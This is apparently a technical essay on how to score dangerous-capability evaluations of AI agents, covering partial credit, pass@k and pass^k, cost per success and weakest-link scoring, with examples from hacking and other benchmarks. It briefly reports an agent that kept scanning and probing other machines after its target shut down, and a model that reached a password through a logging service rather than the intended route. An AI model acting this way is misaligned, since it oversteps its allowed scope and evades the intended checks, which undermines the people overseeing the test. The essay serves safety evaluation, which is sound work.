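Counting completed steps treats them all as equally hard. Weighting the steps doesn't necessarily fix this. Starace and colleagues weighted the steps in PaperBench by importance, which may not match difficulty. Early steps are often easier. Al-Kaswan and colleagues found that agents made most of their progress in the first 20 of up to 60 actions, then tended to get lost. On PaperBench, OpenAI's o1 led people who had or were pursuing machine-learning doctorates for the first few hours, but it barely improved after the first hour, and the people overtook it after about a day. Extrapolating from o1's first hour would have greatly overestimated its later score.

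The order of the stages also affects partial credit. Suppose the two invented models, A (70% at every stage) and B (95% at four stages, 5% at one), attempt the stages in order, and each run ends at its first failure.

| | Partial credit | Whole-chain success |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 39% | 16.8% |
| Model B, weak stage first | 5% | 4.1% |
| Model B, weak stage third | 40% | 4.1% |
| Model B, weak stage last | 71% | 4.1% |

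B's partial credit varies more than fifteenfold depending on where its weak stage falls, though its chance of completing the chain stays the same. A completion bonus like the one in TheAgentCompany narrows the gap but doesn't close it. With the weak stage last, B would still score 38% and A 28%.

Partial credit also assumes that the steps lie on the route the agent takes. Al-Kaswan and colleagues warn that a published solution may describe only one of several routes, so an agent that takes another gets too little credit. They recommend a separate list of steps for each route, though they found no such case in the runs they checked by hand. Kerboua and colleagues handle many unexpected solutions by having a language model read the run when simpler checks fail. *AutomationBench* (2026) avoids the problem by giving no partial credit. It checks only whether each app ends up in the right state,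 so the agent can take any route. In a safety test, ignoring shortcuts could be a serious mistake, because an agent that jumped straight to the last of ten steps might score 10% even though it did all the harm.

Partial credit assumes that unfinished work is worth something. In one WebArena-Pro run, an agent gathered the details for a sales order and filled it in, but ran out of actions before saving it. A person could finish that with one click, so some credit seems fair. Other failures make the earlier work worthless. *Bank-World* (2026), a banking benchmark, sets the score to zero if the agent fails a mandatory requirement.

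### One average from very different agents

Suppose two agents each attempt a ten-step chain ten times, and the chain causes harm only if every step is completed. One agent stops halfway in every run. The other completes the whole chain in five runs and fails at the first step in the other five. Both average 50% partial credit, but the first agent never causes harm and the second causes it in half its runs.

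The general relation is

partial credit = F + (1 − F) × m

where F is the whole-chain success rate and m is the average credit earned by failed runs. The agent that always stops halfway has F = 0 and m = 50%. The all-or-nothing agent has F = 50% and m = 0.

Because m can't be negative, F can't be higher than the partial credit. An average of 5% means the agent completed the chain in at most 5% of its runs, but an average of 50% is compatible with any completion rate from zero to 50%. Low partial credit is therefore useful in an argument that a model is unable to do harm, while high partial credit is much weaker evidence that it can. This limit holds only if every run that completes the harm gets full marks, so it may not hold if an agent can skip listed steps and still complete the harm.

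The completion bonus would give 25% to the agent that always stops halfway and 50% to the all-or-nothing agent. These scores distinguish the two agents, but an agent that completes one run in four and fails immediately in the rest would also score 25%. Publishing F next to the partial credit removes the ambiguity and requires no extra grading, since the evaluator has already graded every step.

### How far partial and full scores diverge

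Three benchmarks report both scores, which makes it possible to work out m. For TheAgentCompany, the table removes the completion bonus first.

| Benchmark | Model | Every step completed | Partial credit | Average credit of failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 48% | 26% |
| WebArena-Pro | GPT 6.1 Sol | 62% | 75% | 34% |
| ClawForge | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 79% | 61% |
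| ClawForge | GPT-5.3-Codex | 41% | 82% | 70% |

On WebArena-Pro, partial-credit scores are 10 to 18 points higher than full-completion scores for all 13 combinations of model and harness. The ranking barely changes, and no combination moves more than two places. Many runs fail early or earn no credit. Of the 633 failed runs by the five coding agents, 258 earned none.

Rankings change much more on ClawForge. GPT-5.3-Codex comes first of seven models on partial credit but fourth on full completion. Claude Opus 4.6 is fifth on partial credit and first on full completion, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 goes from sixth to second. Lai and colleagues found that many failures were near misses. For example, some tasks required an agent to replace an outdated entry, and it failed if it added the correct entry but left the old one in place.

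Partial credit is likely to change the ranking when models differ more in how far they get on failed tasks than in how often they fail. On ClawForge, each of the seven models fully completed between 36% and 45% of the tasks, so differences in the credit earned by failed runs were enough to reorder them. On WebArena-Pro, full completion rates ranged from 5% to 62%, and these differences outweighed those in partial credit.

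Success at the steps can also coexist with a wrong final answer. Nguyen, Soós and colleagues (2026), in *ReplicatorBench*, gave agents 39 published claims from the social and behavioural sciences. The agents had to plan and run a new test of each claim, then decide whether it held up. A language model graded 3,128 checkpoints along the way, and the benchmark separately recorded whether each agent's verdict matched that of human researchers. The last stage, in which the agents interpret their results, gives the clearest comparison:

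| Model | Score on interpretation checkpoints | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 94.5 | 67% |
| GPT-5 | 91.3 | 77% |
| GPT-5-mini | 87.0 | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 82.3 | 62% |

The top two models swap places between the columns, and so do the bottom two. GPT-5 leads o3 by only four verdicts on 39 claims, so their order could easily be chance. GPT-5-mini's result is more striking because it scored 87 on the checkpoints, but its verdicts were no better than guesses. An agent that always answered that the claim held up would have been right 51% of the time.

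In one run, an agent's program crashed because it hadn't loaded its data. The agent fixed the crash by loading the wrong file, which had a similar name. The program then ran without errors and led to the wrong verdict. Every later step depended on having the right data, but checking whether the program ran couldn't detect the mistake.

The high scores for later stages also depend on help from the researchers. Agents were supposed to find new data online for 19 of the studies, but no model found everything it needed for more than three. Nguyen and colleagues then gave the agents the correct data so that this failure wouldn't affect the later stages. That is sensible for studying each stage, but an agent working alone would rarely have reached those stages.

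The choice of grader can also change the results. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the judge, o3's interpretation score fell from 94.5 to 72.1, and o3 dropped from first to third. The verdict scores needed no judge and stayed the same. In *Bank-World*'s longer conversations, Opus had the most full passes with either of two models as judge. It also led in partial credit under one judge, but Gemini led by a tiny margin when Opus was the judge. Partial credit is more exposed to this problem than a check on the final result because it often requires a judgment about whether a step was good enough.

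### Whether half a chain is dangerous

The obvious objection to using partial credit to judge danger is that completing only some of the steps does no harm. An agent that always completes nine steps out of ten scores 90% but never causes the harmful outcome. GPT-5.3-Codex's 82% on ClawForge is a partial-credit score, about twice its success rate.

People often argue that an agent's partial progress matters because a person could finish the job. Cybench allows a rough test of whether human help makes a difference, because its guiding questions act like hints from someone who knows the solution. Eight models each attempted 40 tasks, and together they found 31 flags without the questions and 35 with them. GPT-4o went from five flags to seven, including one for a task that had taken the fastest human team 52 minutes. The hardest task any model solved without the questions had taken the fastest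 team 11 minutes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from seven flags to six. Hints made little difference overall, but these were 2024 models limited to five actions per question, and an attacker could do the difficult steps instead of just giving hints.

Whether a person can finish the task depends on which steps remain. An agent that only surveys a network saves a skilled attacker some time but leaves an unskilled one stuck. An agent that writes a working exploit but fails to copy the files leaves a step that almost anyone could do. Both agents might score 50%. The possibility that a person could finish the task is therefore a good reason to publish the results for each step and compare the missing steps with the skills of the attacker in the threat model, but it doesn't justify treating the average as a measure of danger.

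A later model might also finish the chain. This early-warning argument is a good reason to test the next model more carefully once partial credit starts to rise. But it concerns future risk, and how soon that risk arrives depends on the missing step. A better harness may easily fix a model's failure to save a file, while escaping a browser's sandbox may require a much stronger model. Even within one project, progress on easier steps can be a poor guide to success on the whole task. Starace and colleagues compared o1's scores for writing code with its scores for full replication and found a correlation of only 0.48, where 1 would be perfect.

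An agent that doesn't finish the chain can also do harm that isn't on the list of steps. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a coding agent that fails because of a small syntax error poses a very different risk from one that fails by deleting a branch of a project's code. During a test by Al-Kaswan and colleagues, the target machine shut down but the agent kept running. It scanned the local network and began probing other computers before the researchers noticed and stopped it.

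## Best of several attempts

Average pass rates and partial credit describe a typical run. But an attacker who can run an agent a hundred times may need only one success, so evaluators use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. A company whose agent handles refunds needs nearly every run to work. For that situation, *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k, the probability that all k runs succeed.

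If an agent solves a task with probability p, and its runs don't affect one another, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

An agent with a 10% chance of success per run has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten runs and a one in ten billion chance of succeeding in all ten. At 90% per run, at least one success is practically certain, but the agent succeeds in all ten runs only 35% of the time.

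### Estimating both from a limited number of runs

An evaluator doesn't know p. The obvious way to measure pass@10 is to run the agent ten times and see whether any run succeeds, but this gives a single yes or no for each task, which could easily be luck. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used a steadier method to test Codex, an early OpenAI coding model. The evaluator runs the task n times, where n is at least k, counts the c successes, and calculates

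pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, so the fraction is the share of possible sets of k runs that contain only failures. Suppose an agent succeeds in 2 of 20 runs. A random set of ten runs contains neither success with probability 10/20 × 9/19, or 24%, so the estimate of pass@10 is 76%.

This estimator is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many repeated evaluations. Putting the observed rate of 10% straight into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives 65% instead, but Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased and comes out too low on average. If the true rate is 10%, some evaluations will observe 5% and others 15%. The shortcut turns these into 40% and 80%, which average to 60%, below the correct 65%.

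*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) says that the unbiased estimator requires independent runs and that the number of runs, n, must be reasonably large relative to k. Chen and colleagues used 200 runs per problem for values of k up to 100.

### Why a suite's average can't be converted

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^k works for one task but fails when p is an average over tasks of unequal difficulty. If a suite has two tasks, one that the agent always solves and one that it never solves, the average is 50%, and the formula gives 99.9% for ten attempts. The true figure is still 50%, because all ten attempts at the second task fail. Whenever difficulty varies, the formula overstates pass@k, and p^k understates pass^k. The evaluator therefore has to calculate each measure for every task before averaging the results.

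Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, show how large the error can be. They gave 18 models 507 office tasks, such as changing a booking or granting an employee access to software, and ran each task 20 times. A run counted as a success only if the agent left the company's records in exactly the right state. Here are four of the models:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@20 | pass^20 | Tasks never solved | Tasks always solved |
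|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 79% | 48% | 106 | 241 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58% | 71% | 47% | 147 | 231 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57% | 94% | 18% | 31 | 68 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 52% | 89% | 11% | 54 | 38 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average, and the formula would give both a pass@20 of nearly 100%. Kimi-K3 comes close to that, but GPT-6 Astra falls short because it either solves a task nearly every time or can't solve it at all, so retrying adds little. The same pattern makes it far more reliable than Kimi-K3.

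On office tasks, Qwen3.8-27B, a small model that anyone can download, trails Claude Opus 5 by 15 points on a single run but leads it by 10 points when each has 20 attempts. This shows that the model with the best average isn't necessarily the most useful to someone who can keep trying, though office tasks don't directly measure hacking ability.

Pass^k is harder to estimate than pass@k. For a task solved in c of n runs, *τ-bench* gives an unbiased estimator, C(c, k) / C(n, k), but this is zero whenever c is less than k. With 20 runs and k = 20, a task that the agent solved 19 times counts the same as one it never solved. Li and colleagues therefore used (c/n)^k, which gives that task 36% but is too high on average. The choice of estimator matters most for models with inconsistent results. For Kimi-K3, the unbiased estimate of pass^20 is 13%, the share of tasks it solved in all 20 runs, while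 the published estimate is 18%. For GPT-6 Astra, the two estimates are 46% and 47%.

The formula also overestimates success on tests of hacking skills. On SRE-Bench, a test of reverse engineering, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks on the first attempt and 68.7% within four, according to OpenAI figures in noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The formula gives 96% within four.

### How success grows with more attempts

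In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain why extra attempts help less on a whole suite than on a single task. They analysed attempts by the Pythia family of language models at 128 mathematics problems. On each problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially as attempts are added. Averaged over all the problems, this chance shrinks much more slowly, following a power law. This happens because a few problems have tiny success rates and stay unsolved long after the model has solved the rest.

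If the success rates of the tasks in a suite are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), which is 9% after ten attempts and 1% after a hundred. A task with a 50% success rate has only a 0.1% chance of failing ten times in a row.

An attacker may be able to make thousands of attempts at a task that safety evaluators can try only dozens of times. Schaeffer and colleagues propose estimating how single-attempt success rates vary across tasks, then calculating what a larger number of attempts would achieve. In tests on artificial data, this was as accurate as extending the observed curve and used about 100 to 10,000 times less compute. The forecast still depends on the hardest tasks, for which there is the least evidence. With 50 runs per task, an evaluator will usually see no successes on a task with a 1% success rate, just as on an impossible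 one.

The best temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, also depends on the number of attempts. In tests by Chen and colleagues, one small model did best at a temperature of 0.2 with a single attempt and 0.8 with a hundred, since varied attempts are less likely to fail in the same way. An evaluator who tunes an agent for its average pass rate may therefore underestimate what an attacker could get from the same model with many attempts.

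### Retrying the chain or retrying a stage

Extra attempts help the two invented models, A (70% at every stage) and B (95% at four stages, 5% at one), by different amounts.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| One try at the whole chain | 16.8% | 4.1% |
| Ten tries at the whole chain | 84% | 34% |
| Up to ten tries at each stage, with progress saved | almost 100% | 40% |

The second row applies 1 − (1 − p)^10 to the whole-chain rates. The third row applies the formula to each stage, then multiplies the five results. Model A's chance of passing a stage within ten tries is 1 − 0.3^10, which is more than 99.999%. Model B is just as likely to pass each of its four strong stages, but its chance at the weak one is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%, so its chance of completing the whole chain can't be higher than that.

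Saved progress makes A almost certain to finish, because A's failures are scattered and a second or third try usually succeeds. Saved progress barely helps B, which would need 45 tries at its weak stage to have a 90% chance of passing it. An agent that can't do one stage at all gains nothing from either kind of retry.

The choice between pass@k and pass^k can also reverse the ranking when an evaluator tests the stages separately and averages the results:

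| Average over the five stages | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 70% | 77% |
| pass@10 | almost 100% | 88% |
| pass^10 | 3% | 48% |

Pass@10 ranks A first, as a measure of danger should. It does so because ten attempts make up for A's moderate unreliability but not for B's weak stage. The size of the score is still misleading, as with any average over stages. B scores 88%, more than double its 40% chance of completing the chain with saved progress.

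Whether an attacker can save progress depends on the chain. A stolen password may still work the next day, so an intruder can retry the next stage without stealing it again. Someone whose cell culture dies halfway through an experiment may have to start over. A test that restarts the whole network after each failed run measures the second row of the chain table, and could badly understate how much model A would help an attacker who can keep what each stage produced.

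### Recognising the attempt that worked

A high pass@k is useful to an attacker only if somebody can pick out the successful attempt. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result of letting an oracle choose the best of k answers. An improved version of Codex produced a correct program within 100 attempts for 77.5% of their problems. When they submitted only the program in which the model had the most confidence, it was correct for 44.5% of the problems.

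Success at hacking is often easy to check, because an exploit either opens the server or doesn't. Other work is much harder to check. In data from 12 of the models that Li and colleagues tested, 81% of failed runs ended normally after the agent changed something in the company's records. In 67% of the failures, the last tool the agent used also returned no error. Anyone who judged these runs by how they ended would have accepted most of the failures as successes.

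Retrying a single stage is even harder than retrying the whole chain, because the agent or its operator must notice each failure before moving on. For example, the agent that loaded the wrong file on ReplicatorBench saw no error, so it had no reason to try again. If a mistake only shows up three stages later, the attacker must also repeat the stages in between, and the figure of almost 100% for model A is too high.

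### Expected cost per success

Pass@k also treats all k attempts as free. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes reporting what success costs instead:

expected cost per success = total cost of all runs / number of successful runs

This equals the average cost of a run divided by the success rate. Irregular gives two cases from tests of a leading model:

| Challenge | Success rate | Cost per run | Expected cost per success |
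|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit a misused cryptographic scheme | 1.7% | $3.81 | $224 |
| Move between computers and exploit a known vulnerability | 4.16% | $40.18 | $965 |

Many criminals could spend the $224 needed to solve a challenge that the model solves in only 1.7% of attempts. Irregular argues that evaluators should treat such a challenge as practically solved. The other challenge, which the model solves more often, costs four times as much to solve, so ranking the two by cost reverses their order.

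An attacker who budgets exactly the expected cost will often fail. At a 1.7% success rate, $224 buys about 59 runs, and there is a 36% chance that all of them fail. To be 95% sure of a success, the attacker would need 175 runs, which would cost about $667.

The estimates may be rough. One success in 24 runs would give a rate of 4.16%. If that was the sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.1% to 21% for the true rate and from about $190 to $38,000 for the cost. A published cost is much more useful when the number of successes is reported with it.

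Evaluators can also inflate the cost per success by setting a high limit on each run. In the second case, successful runs cost only $7.15 on average because the agent stopped when it reached its goal, while failed runs continued to the limit of 1,000 steps. If every successful run had finished for under $10, an attacker who stopped each run at $10 would pay at most $240 per success.

Saving progress between attempts lowers the cost further. Suppose each attempt at a stage costs $1 and an agent stops at its first failure. Model A then costs $16.50 per completed chain if it has to start over each time, and $7.10 if it can resume. For model B with its weak stage last, the cost falls from $111 to $24. With the weak stage first, it falls only from $29 to $24, because most of B's failures come before it has completed any stage.

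The number of targets also affects the cost of a successful attack. Suppose an attacker pays $1 per attempt, attempts succeed 50% of the time on half of the possible targets and 0.1% of the time on the other half, and the attacker can't tell which are which. Attacking each target until an attempt succeeds costs an average of $501 per success. Moving to a new target after every failure costs about $4. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) proves that moving on after each failure is the best way to spread independent attempts over many problems. It also shows that if very hard problems are common enough, the expected number of attempts is infinite when the attacker stays with each problem until it is solved.

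An evaluator who runs every task equally often and divides the total cost by the total number of successes gets the $4 figure. That figure is right for a criminal who will attack any victim, but far too low for a spy who needs access to one particular network.

### Where cost is the wrong measure

Irregular recommends the measure for attackers with limited resources who can target many systems, retry with little consequence, and accept a low success rate. It says the measure does not fit a skilled attacker, often working for a state, who is targeting one specific live system where detection would have serious consequences. A failed attempt there can alert the defenders or permanently close off the route, so the attacker needs a high probability of success in very few attempts.

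Even for cheap, repeatable attacks, the cost depends on the attacker. A sophisticated group might build better tools and pay less than the evaluator did, while an amateur who can't reproduce the evaluator's harness would pay more. Prices also fall, so Irregular suggests reporting token counts alongside dollar costs.

If an agent never succeeds, its cost per success is undefined. An evaluator can at best report the amount spent without success, since a task unsolved after $10,000 is very different from one abandoned after $2. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), for example, reports Irregular's tests of GPT-5.2-Codex, a coding model. On short hacking challenges, the average cost per success was $5.90 for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, $17.90 for evading detection and $32.80 for simulated network attacks. The model solved nothing on CyScenarioBench, which links such skills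 into long operations, even though adding the three averages would have suggested that a whole operation cost less than $60.

### METR's case for averaging

In 2024, METR considered whether its protocol should count a task as dangerous if an agent did it only 10% of the time, but decided to average over runs instead. Most tasks in its suite were routine ones that an agent would have to do reliably to gather resources and become hard to shut down. METR argued that an agent that succeeds at each of these 10% of the time is extremely unlikely to succeed at something that chains dozens of them together.

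The arithmetic supports METR's argument if an agent gets only one try at each task. With a 10% chance of success on each of twelve tasks, it would complete them all about once in a trillion attempts. If it gets ten tries at each task and keeps its progress, the chance rises to 0.6%, and with fifty tries it is 94%. METR's argument is therefore strong for steps an agent can't repeat, such as spending its only money, but weak for steps it can, such as guessing at a bug in a program it has copied to its own machine.

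METR allowed exceptions to the argument. It accepted that going from 0% to 10% on a task should count for more than going from 70% to 80%. For tasks such as building a biological weapon, where one success among many parallel attempts might be enough, it suggested giving the agent ten times the budget and letting it choose how to divide that between fresh attempts and one long one. This is probably closer to what an attacker would do than a fixed number of identical runs.

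METR also objected that a threshold of "at least once" is noisy, because a single lucky run can decide the result. The same model might get a lower classification when the evaluator repeats the test, and a developer who wants a particular answer could keep rerunning it. Reporting pass@k from many more than k runs reduces the noise, but this takes a lot of time and compute when a single run lasts hours.

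### Choosing the number of attempts

The choice of k is an assumption about how many tries an attacker gets. OpenAI used three scoring rules in its hacking tests of GPT-5.2-Codex in December 2025. For professional-level capture-the-flag puzzles, it ran each puzzle 16 times and reported pass@12. For CVE-Bench, in which the agent must find and exploit flaws in web applications, it reported pass@1 over three runs. For simulated networks, it counted a scenario as passed if the model completed it at least once in 16 trials.

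A large k suits the puzzles because someone looking for a flaw in a program can often work on a private copy, where nobody sees the failed attempts. Under the unbiased estimator, a puzzle the model solved in just one of its 16 runs would still score 75%. On CVE-Bench, the agent probes an application remotely, without its source code. OpenAI wanted to measure consistency there because consistent success is cheaper and because defenders may detect an attacker who makes many attempts. It judged the model's performance too inconsistent for its "High" level of hacking capability, which also required strong results on the other two tests.

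METR's complaint about noise applies most to the rule for simulated networks. An agent like model B, which completes a chain 4.1% of the time, would pass only 49% of such tests. An agent that fails all 16 trials could still have a true success rate of up to 17%, using a 95% confidence limit. GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI described as its most capable hacking model so far, passed 8 of the 11 scenarios, while the older GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed 9. The newer model failed two scenarios that the older one had solved and solved one that the older one had failed, differences that could easily be due to chance.

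Developers also need to choose k when they test a model's safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes attackers who try over several turns to get harmful help from the model. If an attacker makes k attempts, the defence succeeds only if it stops all of them, so its success rate is pass^k from the defender's side. A safeguard that stops 99% of independent attempts would stop all of a hundred attempts only 37% of the time.

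Newer results from Irregular show how much a model's apparent ability can depend on the scoring rule. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 59% on CyScenarioBench and solved 9 of the 10 scenarios at least once. The average is more relevant when a defender can shut out an intruder after one failure, while the number of scenarios solved at least once is more relevant when the attacker can keep coming back.

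The choice between the two rules can even change which model ranks as stronger. On Irregular's short challenges, GPT-6 Astra's average success rate was higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's in all three categories, though by only one point in evading detection. But GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 challenges at least once, while Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the older model solved all 22. GPT-6 Astra had a perfect average in the other two categories, so both of the challenges it never solved must have involved evading detection. An operation that depended on the skills those two challenges tested would have been possible with the older model but, on this evidence, not with the newer one.

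## Weakest-link scoring

Extra attempts do little for an agent that lacks a skill the operation can't do without. Weakest-link scoring puts that missing skill first. The evaluator measures each skill a chain requires and reports only the lowest result:

weakest-link score = min(s₁, s₂, …, s_n)

Here sᵢ is the agent's success rate at skill i. Model A passes every stage 70% of the time, so it scores 70%. Model B scores 5% because it passes one stage only 5% of the time, and its 95% success rate at the other four doesn't affect the score. Model A therefore ranks higher, as it should on a measure of danger.

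The reasoning comes from reliability engineering, where a series system works only if every part works. Christmas lights used to be wired this way, so one dead bulb put out the whole string. A parallel system works as long as any one of its parts does, like an airliner that can fly on either engine. A chain of required stages is a series system. A second route to the same goal, or a second try at a stage, adds a part in parallel.

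### A ceiling on whole-chain success

A run must pass the weakest stage to complete the chain, so an agent can't complete the chain more often than it passes that stage. This ceiling holds whether or not the stages are independent. If each of A's runs passed either all five stages or none, A would complete the chain in 70% of runs, which is its ceiling. With independent stages, A completes 16.8% of runs and B completes 4.1%, just under B's ceiling of 5%.

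To argue that a model can't carry out an operation, an evaluator needs an upper bound on its success rate. If the model almost never passes one required stage, it almost never completes the operation, so the evaluator hardly needs to test the other stages.

The score is less reliable for comparing models. Suppose one model passes all five stages 60% of the time, and another passes four of them 95% of the time and the fifth 50%. The first model has the higher weakest-link score, but if the stages are independent, it completes the chain in only 8% of runs, while the second completes it in 41%. The score also exaggerates the gap between A and B, making A look 14 times as dangerous when the true figure is about four.

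The ceiling fails if the agent can get round the stage. One of OpenAI's simulated networks required an agent to listen in on traffic, notice that a web server's encryption was faulty, and crack it to get a password. OpenAI found that GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026, instead picked the password out of messages on their way to a logging service. A low score for breaking encryption would have set no limit on that run. (Once OpenAI had closed the gap, the model found the intended flaw as well.)

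A stage may also be easier inside the chain than in its own test. An agent might get into a server 5% of the time with no prior information, but 40% of the time once an earlier stage has given it a list of user names. Retries also raise the ceiling on the chain's success rate. With saved progress and ten tries at each stage, B passes its weak stage 40% of the time, so an evaluator considering such an attacker should take the minimum of the pass@10 rates.

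### Between the average and the minimum

The average and the minimum both belong to one family, the generalised means:

M_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s_n^p) / n)^(1/p)

The exponent p controls how much a weak skill lowers the score. At p = 1, the score is the ordinary average of the rates. As p approaches 0, the score approaches the geometric mean, which is the n-th root of the product of all n rates. At p = −1, it is the harmonic mean, and as p approaches −∞, it approaches the lowest rate.

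| Mean | p | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1 | 70% | 77% |
| Geometric | 0 | 70% | 53% |
| Harmonic | −1 | 70% | 21% |
| Minimum | −∞ | 70% | 5% |

B falls behind A once p drops below about 0.6. The geometric mean suits chains because raising it to the power n gives the product of the rates, which is the rate of completing the whole chain when stages are independent. It therefore ranks models on a given chain in the same order as that rate. Its value is still misleading, because B's geometric mean of 53% is 13 times its chance of completing the chain.

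The United Nations Development Programme made the best-known switch to a geometric mean in 2010, when it stopped averaging the health, education and income scores in its Human Development Index. A country with 0.9 for health and income but 0.3 for education gets 0.70 from an average and 0.62 from a geometric mean. The minimum would be 0.3, however much the country's health or income improved.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) proposes using the same family of means to score general intelligence. It builds on work by Hendrycks and colleagues, who rated models on ten cognitive abilities, such as mathematics and working memory, and averaged the ratings. GPT-5 scored 58% and GPT-4 scored 27%. Fourati calculates the mean for every p from −1 to 1 and averages the results, which lowers GPT-5 to 24% and GPT-4 to 7%. GPT-5's score falls so much mainly because it scored zero for storing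 long-term memories.

Fourati stops at −1 because the pure minimum changes only when the lowest ability improves, which makes it "too sparse to be practical." GPT-4 also scored zero for storing memories, so the minimum would give both models the same score and hide all the progress between them.

Zeros also cause problems for the softer means. A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number and gets 16% for GPT-5. A replacement a thousand times larger would still be tiny, but it would have doubled that score because the mean is taken over ten abilities.

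The score also depends on how finely the evaluator divides the abilities. GPT-5 scored 70% for on-the-spot reasoning, which combines five narrower skills, but it scored zero on one of them, adaptive reasoning. Taking the minimum over narrow skills instead of broad abilities would therefore lower its reasoning score from 70% to zero.

It is hard to say which p is right for general intelligence. Fourati notes that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a hard reasoning test where two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. That is weak support, because there is no reason to expect percentages on unrelated scales to match. Choosing p is easier for chains, because an evaluator who can measure whole-chain success can check which mean ranks the models correctly.

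### OpenAI's three-test rule

The published rule closest to weakest-link scoring is one OpenAI used to decide whether a model's hacking ability was "High". OpenAI gives that rating to models that remove existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks. A model could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities.

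OpenAI examined past incidents in which attackers caused severe harm by either route, and found that all of them required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to scale up the damage or avoid detection. It paired these skills with three tests: capture-the-flag puzzles, simulated networks and CVE-Bench, a public benchmark on web applications. In its December 2025 safety report for GPT-5.2-Codex, OpenAI called excelling on all three tests "necessary but not sufficient" for a High rating.

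If t₁, t₂ and t₃ are the pass marks for the three tests, a model meets the rule when

min(s₁/t₁, s₂/t₂, s₃/t₃) ≥ 1

OpenAI calculates the three scores in different ways, from pass@12 for the puzzles to pass@1 for CVE-Bench. Comparing each score with its own pass mark is therefore sensible, because the lowest of the three would mean very little.

The minimum of the three scores should also be read as "necessary but not sufficient." Failing one test is a reason to rule out a High rating, but passing all three doesn't establish one, because the puzzles test skills in isolation, CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and the simulated networks aren't hardened like a well-defended target.

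OpenAI had already applied the rule in November 2025 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which fell short on both the puzzles and CVE-Bench. A month later, GPT-5.2-Codex was still too inconsistent. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model to pass all three tests. As a precaution, OpenAI treated it as High, though it said it could not be certain the model had the capability.

Consistency was the skill that had held GPT-5.2-Codex back, but GPT-5.3-Codex scored only slightly higher on CVE-Bench, which tests it (90%, compared with 87%). OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap is about three runs out of 102 and could easily be chance. There were other grounds for the new rating, since GPT-5.3-Codex also passed 12 of 15 simulated networks, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex.

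OpenAI repeated the rule in March in its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). In April, it kept the three tests for GPT-5.5 and added a fourth, but left out the sentence about needing to excel on all of them. It focused instead on whether the model had reached "Critical", the level above High. OpenAI restored the sentence in May when it assessed GPT-5.5 Instant, a less capable model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), all three models released in July count as High.

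By September, OpenAI had retired the puzzles and CVE-Bench because models had saturated them. A requirement that every new model meets can't rule anything out. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack from start to finish when given only a general goal. Since either condition is enough, the stronger result determines the rating, as in a parallel system.

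OpenAI is less strict in biology about requiring a model to pass every test. It treated GPT-6 Astra as High even though the model exceeded the threshold on only three of four tests of laboratory skill, which a weakest-link rule would not have allowed. The difference seems reasonable because the four biology tests overlap and measure much the same skill, troubleshooting laboratory work, whereas the three hacking tests measure different skills that past attackers needed together.

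A weakest-link score can cover only the skills that evaluators tested. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* gives GPT-5.3-Codex 86% for network security, 72% for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities and 53% for evading detection, so its weakest-link score would be 53%. But Irregular also found that the model consistently failed to keep its reasoning coherent over several stages. None of the three scores measures that weakness, which may matter more in a long attack than any of the three tested skills.

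### Noise and broken tests

When each skill is tested only a few times, the lowest measured success rate is, on average, below the weakest skill's true rate. Suppose a model has a true success rate of 50% at each of ten skills, and the evaluator tests each skill ten times. By luck, some skills will come out at 60% or 70% and others at 20% or 30%. The weakest-link score is the lowest of these results, so it will be well below 50% even though the model's true rate is 50% at every skill.

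To find the size of the error, let X be the number of successes in ten runs at one skill. The chance that all ten skills reach at least k successes is P(X ≥ k)^10. Adding this up over k = 1 to 10 gives the expected minimum:

0.990 + 0.898 + 0.570 + 0.152 + 0.009 + … ≈ 2.6 successes out of 10

The expected score is therefore about 26%, roughly half the true value. Averaging the same runs would avoid this bias. Running each test a hundred times raises the expected score only to about 42%. Testing twenty skills ten times each lowers it from 26% to 21%, though the model is no worse.

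This error is dangerous in a safety case because the developer wants an upper bound on what the model can do, and the reported number will usually be below the true bound. One remedy that takes fairly little extra testing is to use the first runs only to identify the weakest skill, then run that test again and report the new results. In the example, the second batch would average 50%.

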